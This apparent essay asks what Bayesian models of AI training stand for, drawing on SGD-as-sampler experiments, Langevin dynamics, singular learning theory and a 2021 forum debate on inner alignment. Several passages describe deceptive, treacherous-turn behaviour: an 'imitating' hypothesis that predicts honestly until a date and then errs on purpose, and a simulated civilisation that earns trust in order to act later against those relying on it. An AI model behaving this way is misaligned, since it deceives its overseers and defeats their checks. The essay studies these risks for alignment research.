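# What a Bayesian model of an AI system represents: the training process, the trained model or an ideal learner

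## What a Bayesian model of learning contains, and what it could stand for

Bayesian inference is a way of learning from data that gives each candidate explanation a weight, then raises or lowers the weights according to how well each explanation predicted the data. Researchers in AI alignment, which studies how to make AI systems do what their designers intend, often describe an AI system as a learner of this kind. They then ask which explanation ends up with most of the weight, and whether a system that used it would be safe.

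Machine learning complicates the description because learning can happen in two places. A training process adjusts a neural network until it does well on its training data. The finished network then reads some input, such as a conversation or a list of worked examples, and often gets better at a task as it reads, without any further change to the network. Researchers call this in-context learning. Bayesian mathematics can describe the training process (the training reading) or what the finished network does with its input (the trained-model reading). It can also set out how a perfect learner would reason, as a standard or as a plan for something to build, without describing any existing system (the ideal-learner reading). The equations and the numbers they produce are the same on all three readings, but the numbers mean different things, and an assumption that is harmless on one reading can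 be false on another.

### Hypotheses, weights and evidence

A *hypothesis* is one candidate on the list. For present purposes it is anything that gives a probability to each observation that could come next. The weight it has before the data arrive is its *prior*. The probability it gave to the data that did arrive is its *likelihood*, and the weight it has afterwards is its *posterior*. Bayes' rule connects them: multiply each prior by the matching likelihood, then divide by the total so that the weights again add up to one. For a hypothesis $h$ and data $D$,

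$$w(h \mid D) = \frac{w(h)\,P(D \mid h)}{\sum_{h'} w(h')\,P(D \mid h')}$$

Suppose a learner has to predict a series of yes-or-no observations and has three hypotheses. The honest hypothesis predicts every observation correctly and has a prior of 1/4. The imitating hypothesis makes the same predictions until some later date and the opposite predictions from then on, and has a prior of 1/2. The poor hypothesis gives each observation probability 1/2 and has a prior of 1/4.

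Ten observations arrive, all before the date. The honest and imitating hypotheses each give these observations a probability of 1, and the poor hypothesis gives them $(1/2)^{10}$, or 1/1024. Multiplying each prior by its likelihood gives 0.25, 0.5 and about 0.00024, and dividing by their sum gives posteriors of 0.3332, 0.6664 and 0.0003. Further observations before the date would push the first two towards 1/3 and 2/3, but the imitating hypothesis's weight is already close enough to 2/3 to treat as 0.667.

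The data have nearly eliminated the poor hypothesis, but the imitating hypothesis still has twice the weight of the honest one, as it did at the start. A million more observations before the date would not change that ratio, because the two hypotheses make the same predictions until then and so differ in weight only because of the prior. Alignment researchers worry about a case of this kind, which they call a malign hypothesis. It predicts well until a chosen moment and then errs in order to cause some effect.

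The example also assumes that one of the three hypotheses is right. This is an instance of *realizability*, the assumption that the true hypothesis is in the class and has a prior above zero. If we remove the honest hypothesis and share its weight proportionally between the other two, the same ten observations raise the probability of the imitating hypothesis to 0.9995, and nothing in the calculation shows that a hypothesis is missing.

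A posterior assigns weights to hypotheses but doesn't determine how a learner predicts from them. *Mixture prediction* averages the predictions of all the hypotheses, each counted by its weight. *MAP prediction* (for "maximum a posteriori") uses only the hypothesis with the highest weight. A learner can also draw one hypothesis at random, with chances equal to the weights, and use it from then on. Before the date, it is very hard to tell which method a learner uses, because mixture prediction already gives the correct answer a probability of 0.9998. Suppose that on the date itself the honest hypothesis predicts "yes" and the imitating one predicts "no". Mixture prediction then gives "no" a probability of about 0.667, while MAP prediction gives it a probability of 1. A learner that draws at random picks the imitating hypothesis two times in three, and then also gives "no" a probability of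 1. Its predictions match the mixture only when averaged over many draws.

The gap between the top hypothesis and a random one widens when the hypotheses are settings of a neural network's parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, because these vary continuously. *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017) gives the derivation. The loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce, is like a landscape with valleys. MAP prediction uses the lowest point. A random draw lands in a given valley with a probability proportional to the posterior added up over the whole valley, so it can be more likely to land in a broad valley than in a deeper, narrow one. That would explain why a single random draw often does better on new data than the lowest point.

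### How a network comes out of training

Developers train most networks by *stochastic gradient descent* (SGD), and rarely by drawing parameters at random and keeping the ones that fit. SGD starts from random parameters, measures the error on a small batch of examples, shifts every parameter a little in the direction that reduces that error, and repeats. A large network can fit the same examples in many ways, and *inductive bias* is whatever makes training end at one fit rather than another. This bias must be strong, because networks that can memorise images with random labels, which teaches them nothing about new images, still learn well from images with correct labels. *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues, 2020) starts from this puzzle.

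The other term needed here is *mesa-optimiser*, from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019). The paper calls a system an optimiser if it searches internally through possible outputs or plans for ones that score high on an objective it explicitly represents. SGD is an optimiser in this sense. If the network it produces is one too, that network is a mesa-optimiser, and its objective may differ from the one used in training. Getting the two objectives to match is the *inner alignment problem*. In the paper's toy example, an agent learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. It may have learned to go to doors or to go to red things, and its training score is perfect either way. As with the honest and imitating hypotheses, the training data fit both possibilities, though no intent is involved here. Testing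 the agent in a maze with a blue door could distinguish them.

### What the 0.667 means

On the first reading, the model represents the training process. Each hypothesis is a function that a network could end up computing, and the ten observations are the training data. The 0.667 is then a frequency over training runs rather than anyone's degree of belief. If we trained 900 networks from different random starting points, about 600 should end up computing the imitating function and about 300 the honest one, with each network computing only one of the two.

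Mingard and colleagues measured such frequencies by training between ten thousand and a million networks on the same data and counting how often each labelling of a fixed set of test inputs turned up. Their prior is the probability that a network with randomly drawn parameters computes a given function before any training. Their likelihood is cruder than the one above: 1 if the function fits all the training data, 0 otherwise. The posterior is therefore the distribution over functions that remains after discarding every random network that gets a training example wrong. Whether SGD produces functions at the rates this posterior gives is an empirical question, and the rates could have differed.

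On the trained-model reading, training is over and the ten observations are ten items in the input of one finished network. The hypotheses are now about the source of those items, for example that the author of the text is reliable, or is reliable only up to a date. Here 0.667 is a degree of confidence within a single network, and it should show in the network's output on the date. Running the network again on the same text gives the same 0.667, because the number is not the chance that training produces one network rather than another. With a fresh text, the weights on the hypotheses return to the prior. The imitating hypothesis now describes the author of the text, and a network that gives it weight may simply be predicting the text well, since some authors are like that.

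On the ideal-learner reading, 0.667 is the confidence that a rational reasoner with this prior should have after seeing this evidence. The figure follows from the prior and Bayes' rule, so no measurement of an existing machine could show it to be wrong. A critic could still ask why the imitating hypothesis should have a prior of 1/2, or point out that no computer could compute the sum over a realistic list of hypotheses.

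The three readings have very different practical consequences. On the training reading, someone who trains and deploys one network has a two-in-three chance of getting a system that changes its behaviour on the date. The trained-model reading doesn't imply this, because the network is uncertain about its text and will hedge. On the ideal-learner reading, there is nothing to deploy yet, and behaviour on the date depends on which rule the designer attaches to the posterior.

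### The exchange of 2021

A disagreement on this point arose over *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021), which describes a Bayesian learner that imitates a demonstrator and asks the demonstrator to act when its leading hypotheses make different predictions. In February 2021 the first author, posting as michaelcohen (2021), presented the work in *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* on the AI Alignment Forum, a website for technical alignment research. He wrote that the construction bounds what mesa-optimisers could accomplish.

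Evan Hubinger, first author of the paper that introduced the term inner alignment, objected in the comments on michaelcohen's post that the work had assumed the problem away by treating the trained model as a perfect Bayesian. He wrote that developers actually train a network and hope that the inductive biases of training yield a model that does the right thing, with no guarantee that they will get a perfect Bayesian or anything else in particular.

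Rohin Shah replied that the Bayesian updating was the process that selects models. It selects among hypotheses about the demonstrator, which can themselves be optimisers, and it can select a bad one. His example was a hypothesis that simulates an alien civilisation. The civilisation realises it is in a simulation, predicts well so that the updating will favour it, and later acts against whoever relies on its predictions. Shah argued that an algorithm that makes this unlikely does something about inner alignment, whether or not it helps much in practice.

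Hubinger withdrew the objection because he had taken the updating to represent the model when it represented the training process. He still thought that most of the danger lies in the ways gradient descent is *not* a perfect Bayesian. Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, had called the original objection unfair, since the inner alignment problem exists even for perfect Bayesians and solving it in that setting is progress. She considered the lack of good mathematics for deep learning a separate and broader problem. Hubinger answered that he sees the vast majority of the existential risk in that broader problem, so they still disagreed about how much the mathematics was worth.

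Later in the thread, Hubinger told Cohen that he might be being pedantic, but that people who build mathematical models should point out what those models represent in the real world, "since that's how you know whether your assumptions are reasonable or not". He wrote that the Bayesian learner in Cohen's analysis could represent either what we want trained models to be doing or how we want the training process to work. He had first thought Cohen meant the former, then realised Cohen meant the latter.

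His first reading was an easy mistake to make. The imitator that Cohen and colleagues describe has no separate training phase. They say its training never ends; it moves gradually from mostly asking the demonstrator to mostly acting alone. One algorithm both selects the hypotheses and chooses the actions, so the usual distinction between training process and trained model doesn't apply. But they call the prior the imitator's "initial belief distribution", and the imitator is what acts. In deep learning, the trained network is what acts, so someone who works in that field can easily take the imitator's beliefs to be inside a network.

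Shah and Hubinger also agreed less than it seemed. In Shah's own summary, further down the same page, Bayesian updating selects the model *in place of* gradient descent, which is a proposal for a different kind of machine. When Hubinger withdrew, he accepted that it is relevant to *model* gradient descent as Bayesian, which is a claim about the machines people already train. Both options he later offered Cohen concern what "we want", so both are specifications. "It's about the training process" correctly answered the question Hubinger had raised, but it left open whether that training process exists.

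### Four questions that identify a reading

Philosophers of science have terms for what Hubinger was asking for. Weisberg (2016), in *Modeling*, holds that a model consists of a structure (here, the equations) and an interpretation that the modeller supplies. Part of the interpretation is an *assignment*, which maps parts of the model to parts of the target. The same exponential function can describe a growing population or a nuclear chain reaction. The modeller also decides which features of the model to take seriously, and how closely its output and inner structure must match the target's. Two people can therefore use the same model and mean different things by it, as Weisberg (2004) had already stressed in *Who is a Modeler?*

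For a Bayesian model of an AI system, four questions are usually enough to recover the assignment.

| Question | Training reading | Trained-model reading | Ideal-learner reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is a hypothesis? | A function the network could compute | A task or source the input could come from | A program or policy that could generate the data |
| What event counts as an update? | Conditioning on training data | The arrival of another item in the input, with parameters fixed | The arrival of an observation, by definition |
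| What does a prior probability measure? | How readily the network computes that function before the data count | The weight that earlier training has left on that kind of source | The confidence that the theorist or designer grants in advance |
| What acts on the posterior? | Nothing inside the system; a training run delivers one network | The later computations of the same network | Whatever rule the designer writes down |

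On the training reading, Mingard and colleagues use an update that conditions on the whole training set at once, not one that corresponds to a single step of SGD. They treat SGD's many small steps as a separate process and compare its end result with the outcome of that single update. The claim that each gradient step *is* a Bayesian update goes further and needs its own evidence.

Cohen and colleagues answer all four questions explicitly. A hypothesis is a policy the demonstrator might be following. The imitator updates only when the demonstrator acts, because its own actions don't count as evidence about the demonstrator. One prior they suggest halves a program's weight for each extra bit of length. The imitator applies a cautious rule to the few policies with the most weight to choose an action or call for help. The paper therefore specifies a learner, though it may also help explain SGD.

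Guarantees depend on the answer to the last question. In the forum discussion, michaelcohen noted that the error bound for full Bayesian prediction grows with the logarithm of the inverse of the prior weight on the truth, whereas the bound for MAP prediction grows with the inverse itself. If the prior weight on the truth is one in a million, the logarithm is about 20 (in base 2) and the inverse is a million. A theorem about mixture prediction therefore doesn't automatically apply to a process that ends with one hypothesis. Much of the rest of the thread was about whether SGD is such a process.

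### Describing a system and specifying one

The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels for analysing any system that processes information, and Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025) apply them to AI in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*. The computational level covers the problem a system solves and the ideal solution to it. The algorithmic level covers the representations and procedures that approximate that solution, and the implementation level covers the physical or numerical parts that carry them out. Bayesian models usually sit at the computational level, which is close to the ideal-learner reading, but they don't have to. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) argues that choosing a formalism doesn't commit anyone to a level. On the trained-model reading, "the network is Bayesian" could mean that its outputs match the ideal ones, or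 that something inside it keeps track of the weights. The second claim is much stronger, and evidence that the outputs match doesn't establish it.

Marr's levels are all ways of analyzing an existing system. A description of a system is wrong if it doesn't match the system, but a specification states what a system should do, so a mismatch means that the system is faulty or hasn't been built yet. The ideal-learner reading covers specification and also a more modest use, in which the Bayesian answer is a standard to compare the system against. Ku and colleagues have this second use in mind when they say that a Bayesian model can help even if the system only roughly approximates Bayesian inference, since its departures from the ideal are what need explaining at another level.

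The same finding can matter in different ways depending on which of these someone means. Ku and colleagues report that when researchers asked GPT-4, a language model from 2023, for the probabilities of logically related events, its answers systematically broke rules of probability, such as the rule that the probabilities of an event and its opposite add up to one. This is evidence against the claim that the network reasons as a Bayesian, but it isn't conclusive, because the probabilities a network writes out on request may not be the ones that govern its predictions. For someone who uses Bayes as a standard of comparison, the finding measures how GPT-4 departs from that standard. A designer who wants to build a Bayesian learner can conclude only that GPT-4 isn't one, and the finding has no bearing on whether SGD selects functions at Bayesian rates.

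Whether an assumption is reasonable also depends on whether the model describes a design or an existing training process. *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* assumes realizability, meaning that the prior gives positive weight to the true model of the demonstrator, and adds that the imitator can simply be bigger than the demonstrator. A designer can reasonably assume this, because they choose the list of hypotheses and can make it longer by using more computation. Someone describing an existing training process instead has to find out which functions the network can compute and how readily training reaches them, and the function they hope for may not be among them.

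## The view that the model describes the training process

Researchers can start to learn how readily training reaches a function by studying untrained networks. A network with random parameters already computes some function, usually a useless one. If we choose the parameters at random many times, some functions appear far more often than others because far more parameter settings compute them. On the view that the Bayesian model describes the training process, these differences in frequency largely determine which function training will produce.

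The argument for this view is based on volume. Parameter settings are points in a space with one dimension for each parameter, and each function corresponds to the region of settings that produce it. Suppose two functions fit the training data equally well, but one region has $10^{20}$ times the volume of the other. Training could still reach the function with the smaller region more often, but only if it favored that function by a factor of more than $10^{20}$ regardless of volume. The details of SGD, such as batch size, do change the odds, but it would be surprising if they changed them by that much.

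Mingard and colleagues argue by comparing the volume of parameter settings that compute a function with the volume of starting points from which SGD ends at that function. They expect the two volumes to correlate when the first differs between functions by many orders of magnitude. They call the argument heuristic, and it gives no reason to expect a correlation when the functions that fit the data occupy similar volumes of parameter space.

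### The two probabilities

Write $f_\theta$ for the function that a network computes with parameters $\theta$, and $S$ for the training set. In symbols, the prior from the previous section is

$$P(f) = \Pr_{\theta \sim p_0}\left[f_\theta = f\right]$$

where $p_0$ is the distribution from which developers draw a network's starting parameters, usually a bell curve around zero. For a function that fits $S$, the posterior is

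$$P_B(f \mid S) = \frac{P(f)}{\sum_{f' \text{ fits } S} P(f')}$$

and for any other function it is zero. $P_{SGD}(f \mid S)$ is the chance that SGD, starting from random parameters and training on $S$ until it makes no mistakes, ends at $f$.

These formulas specify the training reading's answers to the four identifying questions. The prior measures how much of the parameter space produces a given function, with more weight on regions where starting parameters are more likely to fall. The training reading is then the claim that $P_{SGD}$ is close to $P_B$, even though $P_{SGD}$ depends on gradients, batches and learning rates, which do not appear in $P_B$.

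### What the 2021 experiment found

Mingard and colleagues did their main test on a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 units each. They trained it on 10,000 images from the MNIST collection to tell odd handwritten digits from even ones. They treated each possible labelling of 100 test images as a separate function. There are $2^{100}$ such labellings, or about $1.3 \times 10^{30}$, and a network this large could produce any of them while classifying every training image correctly.

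Counting trained networks gives an estimate of $P_{SGD}$, but counting random ones can't do the same for $P_B$, because a random network would practically never get 10,000 images right. Mingard and colleagues instead used a Gaussian process approximation. As the layers of a random network get wider, its outputs on any set of inputs come to follow a joint normal distribution, which can be conditioned on data using known formulas. With squared-error loss, they could sample from the resulting posterior directly and round each output to a label. With cross-entropy, the more usual loss for classification, they needed a further approximation, and the match between $P_B$ and $P_{SGD}$ was somewhat looser.

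With squared error, the same few tens of functions, out of $10^{30}$, accounted for 90% of the probability under both methods. For these functions, the two probabilities typically differed by less than a factor of ten, which is small given that the average function that fits the training data has a probability of about $10^{-30}$. The 913 functions that appeared in both samples accounted for 97.70% of $P_{SGD}$ and 99.96% of $P_B$. The trained networks misclassified 1.88% of test images on average, and the Gaussian process misclassified 1.61%.

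The correlation also held, though it was sometimes weaker, for convolutional networks on pictures of clothing, for a recurrent network that classified film reviews as positive or negative, and for a small dataset of measurements of the ionosphere. It held for several popular variants of SGD as well. Mingard and colleagues concluded that the main source of inductive bias is the map from parameters to functions, which exists before training, and that SGD contributes much less.

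The matching functions provide less independent evidence than their number suggests. Mingard and colleagues also found that each test image has its own chance of being misclassified, and that mistakes on different images are roughly independent. The probability of a whole labelling is therefore close to the product of 100 separate probabilities, one for each image. As a result, two methods that have trouble with the same few images will agree about hundreds of labellings. This agreement is real, but it is mostly about which images are hard.

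The limits of the test set matter more for alignment. The honest and imitating functions of the previous section differ only after a certain date. If none of the 100 test inputs comes from after that date, the experiment counts the two as one function. A researcher could add later inputs, but doubling the test set roughly squares the number of networks that need to be trained. Even a million runs give almost no information about functions that SGD reaches less than one time in a million. For functions that make many errors, Mingard and colleagues only conjecture that $P_{SGD}$ falls off as $P_B$ does.

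They also report differences between the two probabilities, which they call second-order effects. With cross-entropy loss and Adam, a variant of SGD, raising the batch size from 32 to 512 increased the average test error from 1.13% to 2.67%. Quadrupling the learning rate then lowered it to 2.14%. $P_B$ doesn't depend on batch size or learning rate, so it can't account for these changes.

A larger discrepancy appeared when 20% of the training images had random labels. The trained networks got 13.4% of test images wrong, against 5.80% for the Gaussian process. Functions that both methods found made up 99.3% of $P_B$ but only 24.3% of $P_{SGD}$, so about three quarters of training runs ended at functions that the Gaussian process samples had missed. The volume argument predicts weaker agreement here, because fitting random labels requires more complicated functions, and no small group of these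 has vastly more volume than the rest. People train many useful networks on data with wrong or inconsistent labels, so this case is not unusual.

### What later work revised

Mingard (2025), in *Generalisation & Optimisation in Neural Networks*, his doctoral thesis, returns to the question and gives the answer that it depends on the network. For the small networks of the original experiments he summarises the relation as

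$$\log P_{OPT}(f \mid S) \approx a \log P_B(f \mid S) + \text{constant}$$

where $P_{OPT}$ is the same quantity as $P_{SGD}$ for any optimiser, and $a$ is near 1 but usually a little above it. An exponent above 1 exaggerates whatever the posterior already favours. If the imitating function has twice the posterior weight of the honest one and $a$ is 1.5, training would produce it about 2.8 times as often.

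The thesis also explains when to expect the match. The Gaussian process describes a network whose earlier layers barely move from their random starting values, so nearly all the learning happens in the last layer. Very wide networks with the usual settings behave roughly like this, but in networks trained for harder tasks, the earlier layers generally change to pick out useful properties of the input, a process researchers call feature learning. In one of Mingard's examples, a convolutional network with frozen earlier layers needed about 1,000 units feeding its final layer to fit the digit images, while 20 were enough when all layers could learn.

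Mingard's thesis includes unpublished experiments with a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs. The trained networks and the Gaussian process had average accuracies within two percentage points of each other, but they got different images right. The Gaussian process misclassified two of the images about 75% of the time, compared with about 5% for the trained networks.

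In another of his experiments, training produced a single network whose predictions were close to the posterior's average, rather than a function drawn at random from the posterior. He gave a five-layer network unusually large starting parameters, which make the functions of random networks erratic. A single draw from the Gaussian process posterior then got 41.0% of test digits wrong, while a trained network got 9.81% wrong. Combining many draws by vote on each image would do about as well as the trained network. The previous section's estimate that two runs in three would yield the imitating function assumed random draws, so it would be wrong in a case like this one.

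The CIFAR-10 result leaves open whether some other Bayesian posterior describes the training of such networks, because the comparison was with the posterior of an infinitely wide network, which has no feature learning. A network of ordinary width has its own posterior, which can look quite different. In *A Simple Mean Field Model of Feature Learning*, Göring, Nam and colleagues (2025) trained networks with 512 hidden units on a task where the answer depends on only a few of the inputs, using a method that in principle samples from the posterior. Once the dataset passed a critical size, a few units aligned strongly with the relevant inputs and the error dropped quickly. So feature learning can be part of a Bayesian posterior, and a mismatch with the Gaussian process could come from the infinite-width approximation, from SGD or from both.

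Other recent work doubts the exact claim but keeps a looser one. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) calls it likely false that training real networks samples from the Bayesian posterior. It favours the weaker claim that the optimiser chooses among low-loss parameters in a reasonably fair way relative to the prior, and that the architecture makes simple functions abundant. Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2025), in *Almost Bayesian*, model the late stages of SGD as diffusion through a porous material. They conclude that, with reasonable settings, SGD settles locally into a tempered posterior, which weights the data more or less heavily than Bayes' rule does. They also correct for how easily SGD can reach each set of parameters from its current position.

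### Gradient descent with added noise

There is one training method for which the Bayesian description is a theorem. It is called Langevin dynamics, and it differs from ordinary gradient descent by adding random noise at each step. Let $\ell(\theta)$ be the average squared error over $n$ training examples. Weight decay, a common addition to training, pulls every parameter towards zero with strength $\gamma$. Together they give a quantity to minimise,

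$$U(\theta) = \ell(\theta) + \frac{\gamma}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

and each step moves the parameters downhill on $U$ and then jolts them:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\,\nabla U(\theta_t) + \sqrt{2T\eta}\;\xi_t$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, $\xi_t$ is noise drawn independently at each step from a standard normal distribution in every direction, and the temperature $T$ sets the strength of the noise.

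Now imagine a huge number of networks all training this way, and let $p(\theta)$ be the density of networks at each parameter setting. When the steps are very small, the density changes according to

$$\frac{\partial p}{\partial t} = \nabla \cdot \left(p\,\nabla U + T\,\nabla p\right)$$

The first term in the brackets describes networks sliding downhill, which concentrates them. The second describes the noise spreading them out again. The density stops changing if the two cancel everywhere, so that $T\,\nabla p = -p\,\nabla U$. Dividing by $Tp$ gives $\nabla \log p = -\nabla U / T$, and therefore

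$$p(\theta) \propto e^{-U(\theta)/T} = e^{-\gamma\lVert\theta\rVert^2/2T} \times e^{-\ell(\theta)/T}$$

This is a prior multiplied by a likelihood. The prior is a normal distribution with mean zero and variance $T/\gamma$. The likelihood is the probability of the training labels if each label equals the network's output plus normal noise with variance $s^2$. This variance is $nT/2$, because $\ell/T$ is the sum of squared errors divided by $nT$, and the exponent of a normal likelihood is the same sum divided by $2s^2$. Göring and colleagues match the terms in the same way, but they use $\kappa^2 = T/2$ in place of $s^2$ and write the factor of $n$ separately.

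Because of the factor of $n$, if a developer enlarges the dataset without changing the temperature, the process acts as though each label had become less reliable, so the extra data don't sharpen the posterior as they should. To represent a fixed noise variance $s^2$ in the labels, the temperature has to fall as $2s^2/n$. For a variance of 0.01 and 10,000 examples, the temperature is 0.000002. Weight decay has to fall in proportion to the temperature to keep the prior the same.

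Ordinary SGD meets few of the conditions for this result. Each step uses a random batch of examples, which adds noise, but this noise is stronger in some directions than others and changes from place to place. Mingard and colleagues note that, for this reason, SGD doesn't converge exactly to the posterior. Its steps are also too large for the small-step limit to hold exactly, and *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* lists as a separate problem that SGD's density isn't Bayesian on small scales. Some developers use no weight decay, in which case the result has no normal prior.

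Training time is a further difficulty, even for Langevin dynamics. The density reaches its final form only after the networks have moved between all the good regions, which takes unrealistically long for deep networks. Developers stop training far earlier, and how this affects which function is learned depends on path dependence and computational barriers.

The prior in the Langevin result also has a different source from the prior in the experiment. After enough time, the distribution of parameters under Langevin dynamics no longer depends on the starting parameters, and the prior comes entirely from weight decay. In the experiment, the prior is the distribution of starting parameters. The two priors coincide if a developer sets $T/\gamma$ equal to the variance of the starting parameters, but nothing in ordinary practice ensures that.

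The theorem can't explain the 2021 results, because Mingard and colleagues stopped each run the first time the network got the whole training set right. They instead suggest a comparison with evolution. In simulations of RNA evolution, each molecular shape appears roughly in proportion to the number of genetic sequences that produce it. The common shapes turn up first, long before the population could settle into a steady state. If SGD works similarly, it could approximate the Bayesian posterior over functions without sampling from the posterior over parameters. Mingard and colleagues say this analogy needs further work.

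### How the posterior trades fit against simplicity

If we accept for now that training lands roughly where most of the posterior's weight is, we can use singular learning theory, developed by the mathematician Sumio Watanabe, to work out where that is for large datasets. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (Cullen, Estan-Ruiz et al., 2026) uses the theory to compare basins, which are neighbourhoods of parameters around a good solution.

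The theory starts by measuring how quickly a basin shrinks as we become stricter about what counts as good. Let $V(\varepsilon)$ be the volume of parameters in the basin whose loss is within $\varepsilon$ of the minimum. For small $\varepsilon$, it is roughly proportional to $\varepsilon^\lambda$, apart from a logarithmic factor, and the exponent $\lambda$ is the local learning coefficient. If a model has two parameters, $a$ and $b$, and its loss is $a^2 + b^2$, the good parameters form a disc of area $\pi\varepsilon$, so $\lambda$ is 1. If the loss is just $a^2$, $b$ has no effect and the good parameters form a strip whose width is proportional to $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, so $\lambda$ is 1/2. Dividing $\varepsilon$ by 100 divides the disc's area by 100 but the strip's by only 10.

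In models where every parameter matters separately, $\lambda$ is half the number of parameters. Neural networks have many directions in which the parameters can move without changing the function, and these make $\lambda$ smaller. The networks that Cullen and colleagues study square the input to each hidden unit, so doubling a unit's incoming weights and dividing its outgoing weights by four leaves the function unchanged. A network with ten inputs, four hidden units and five outputs has 60 parameters and one such direction for each hidden unit. Their formula gives a typical solution a $\lambda$ of 28 instead of 30.

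We can now work out how much posterior weight a basin has. With $n$ training examples and an average loss of $L$ per example, the likelihood is $e^{-nL}$. Parameters whose loss is more than about $1/n$ above the basin's minimum contribute little, because the exponential has already made them negligible. The basin's weight is then roughly $e^{-nL}$, with $L$ at its minimum, multiplied by the volume $V(1/n)$, which behaves like $n^{-\lambda}$. Taking minus the logarithm gives the free energy,

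$$F_n \approx nL + \lambda \log n$$

with a remaining error that grows no faster than $\log\log n$. A lower free energy means more posterior weight, and a difference of $x$ between two basins makes the odds $e^x$ to 1.

Suppose a simple solution has a loss of 0.021 and a $\lambda$ of 10, and a more complex one has a loss of 0.020 and a $\lambda$ of 12.

| Training examples | Free energy, simple | Free energy, complex | Approximate posterior odds |
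|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 90.1 | 102.9 | 370,000 to 1 for the simple one |
| 10,000 | 302.1 | 310.5 | 4,500 to 1 for the simple one |
| 19,800 | 514.7 | 514.7 | even |
| 30,000 | 733.1 | 723.7 | 12,000 to 1 for the complex one |

The simple solution has nearly all the weight up to about 19,800 examples, even though it fits slightly worse. Beyond that, its worse fit outweighs its simplicity, because the difference in fit grows in proportion to $n$ while the difference in complexity grows only with $\log n$. Researchers call this abrupt change a phase transition.

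If the two losses were equal, there would be no changeover, and the odds in favour of the simple solution would keep growing as $n^2$. The odds between the honest and imitating hypotheses, by contrast, stayed at 2 to 1 however many observations arrived, because each hypothesis made one fixed set of predictions. A basin contains many slightly different functions, and more data keep eliminating the ones that are slightly wrong, faster in the basin with the larger $\lambda$. If every parameter setting in each of two regions gave exactly the right predictions, more data would eliminate nothing and the odds would not change.

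Since $n$ counts examples, the table doesn't describe what happens as training continues on a fixed dataset. Cullen and colleagues are careful about this because they study grokking, in which a network memorises its training data early and only much later, often suddenly, starts to do well on new data. They use $\lambda$ to determine which basin the posterior favours, and leave the timing of the move between basins to the dynamics of SGD. In their experiments, estimates of $\lambda$ during training tracked the onset of generalisation. This is consistent with SGD moving towards the favoured basin, but the formula doesn't guarantee that SGD will reach it.

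One can also object that the theory leaves out most of the explanation of why networks do well on new data. A small $\lambda$ means that many neighbouring parameter settings do almost equally well, whether or not the function describes the world. Someone could design an architecture in which absurd functions have small $\lambda$, and the free-energy formula would still hold. Mingard and colleagues similarly point out that a bias towards simple functions helps only if simple functions describe the data. On this objection, the theory needs a separate explanation of why the functions with small $\lambda$ in real architectures are the useful ones.

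One reply is that $\lambda$ controls the expected error of Bayesian prediction on new data when there is a lot of data, whatever the functions look like. Another is that researchers can calculate $\lambda$ for particular networks, as Cullen and colleagues do when they compare memorising with generalising solutions. I think these replies leave most of the objection unanswered, because the error guarantee is for new data from the same source as the training data, while the cases that worry alignment researchers involve a change of circumstances.

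### From networks to programs

Bushnaq (2025), in *From SLT to AIT*, proves a bound that doesn't need new data to resemble old data. It concerns an ideal Bayesian learner that begins with a uniform prior over all parameter settings in a bounded box, updates exactly, and predicts with the mixture. Some probabilistic program generates yes-or-no labels for a series of inputs, and the inputs can come from anywhere, in any order. Pick any parameter setting $w^*$ and any tolerance $\varepsilon$. Over $N$ predictions, the learner's expected total loss in bits satisfies

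$$\text{loss of the learner} \le \text{loss of } w^* + C(w^*, \varepsilon) + N\varepsilon$$

$C$ is minus the base-2 logarithm of the fraction of the box whose parameters give log-probabilities within $\varepsilon$ of those given by $w^*$ on every possible input.

The proof starts with the probability that the learner assigns to the whole series of labels, which is the product of its successive predictions. This equals the average, over the box, of the probability that each parameter setting assigns to the series. Dropping the contributions of settings that don't closely match $w^*$ can only lower this average. Each remaining setting assigns the series at least $2^{-N\varepsilon}$ times the probability that $w^*$ assigns it. Taking the negative logarithm turns the size of the remaining region into $C$ and the factor $2^{-N\varepsilon}$ into $N\varepsilon$.

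If the matching region is $2^{-1000}$ of the box and the tolerance is 0.001, then over 100,000 predictions the learner loses at most 1,100 bits more than $w^*$, or 0.011 bits per prediction. This holds even if the kind of input changes halfway through, as long as $w^*$ keeps predicting well.

The bound has the same form as an older one for learners that use computer programs as hypotheses, where the length of the shortest suitable program takes the place of $C$. Bushnaq attributes this to the bits that a short program leaves unused. If all programs are 100 bits long but a task needs only 20 bits, the other 80 can take any value, so a fraction $2^{-20}$ of all programs do the task. In a network, parameters that don't affect the output play the same role as the unused bits. A uniform prior therefore favours simple solutions in both cases, even though nobody built in that preference.

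Bushnaq offers two conjectures about whether networks and programs favour the same solutions. The first is that a learner using programs does nearly as well as one using networks, which he guesses is roughly true because programs can simulate networks. The second is that a learner using networks does nearly as well as one using programs. Applying results about programs to deep learning requires this second conjecture, which he thinks is false for architectures in general. His definition of a network is broad enough to include a family of polynomials, and he doubts that a uniform prior over polynomials is much like one over programs. He hoped to prove the second conjecture for transformers, the architecture behind current language models, when they write out intermediate steps, but he found it hard to stop the unused parameters from interfering with the calculation.

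This bound, like the one for full Bayesian prediction in the 2021 exchange, applies to a mixture of hypotheses, but ordinary training produces one network. In the earlier example, the same reasoning limits the mixture's total loss to 2 bits, because the honest hypothesis has a prior of 1/4. The mixture loses about 0.41 bits before the date and 1.58 bits on it. A single hypothesis drawn at random has no such limit, because the loss is infinite if the imitating hypothesis is drawn.

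### Fine-tuning as a second update

Developers rarely stop after one round of training. They first train a language model on a very large body of text, then fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples of the behaviour they want. For an exact Bayesian learner the second stage is simple. The posterior from the first dataset $D_1$ serves as the prior for the second, $D_2$:

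$$w(h \mid D_1, D_2) \propto w(h \mid D_1)\,P(D_2 \mid h)$$

If the Bayesian model describes the training process, it is difficult to treat fine-tuning as a second update. The first stage of training produces one network, which computes one function, so there are no other functions for the fine-tuning data to reweight.

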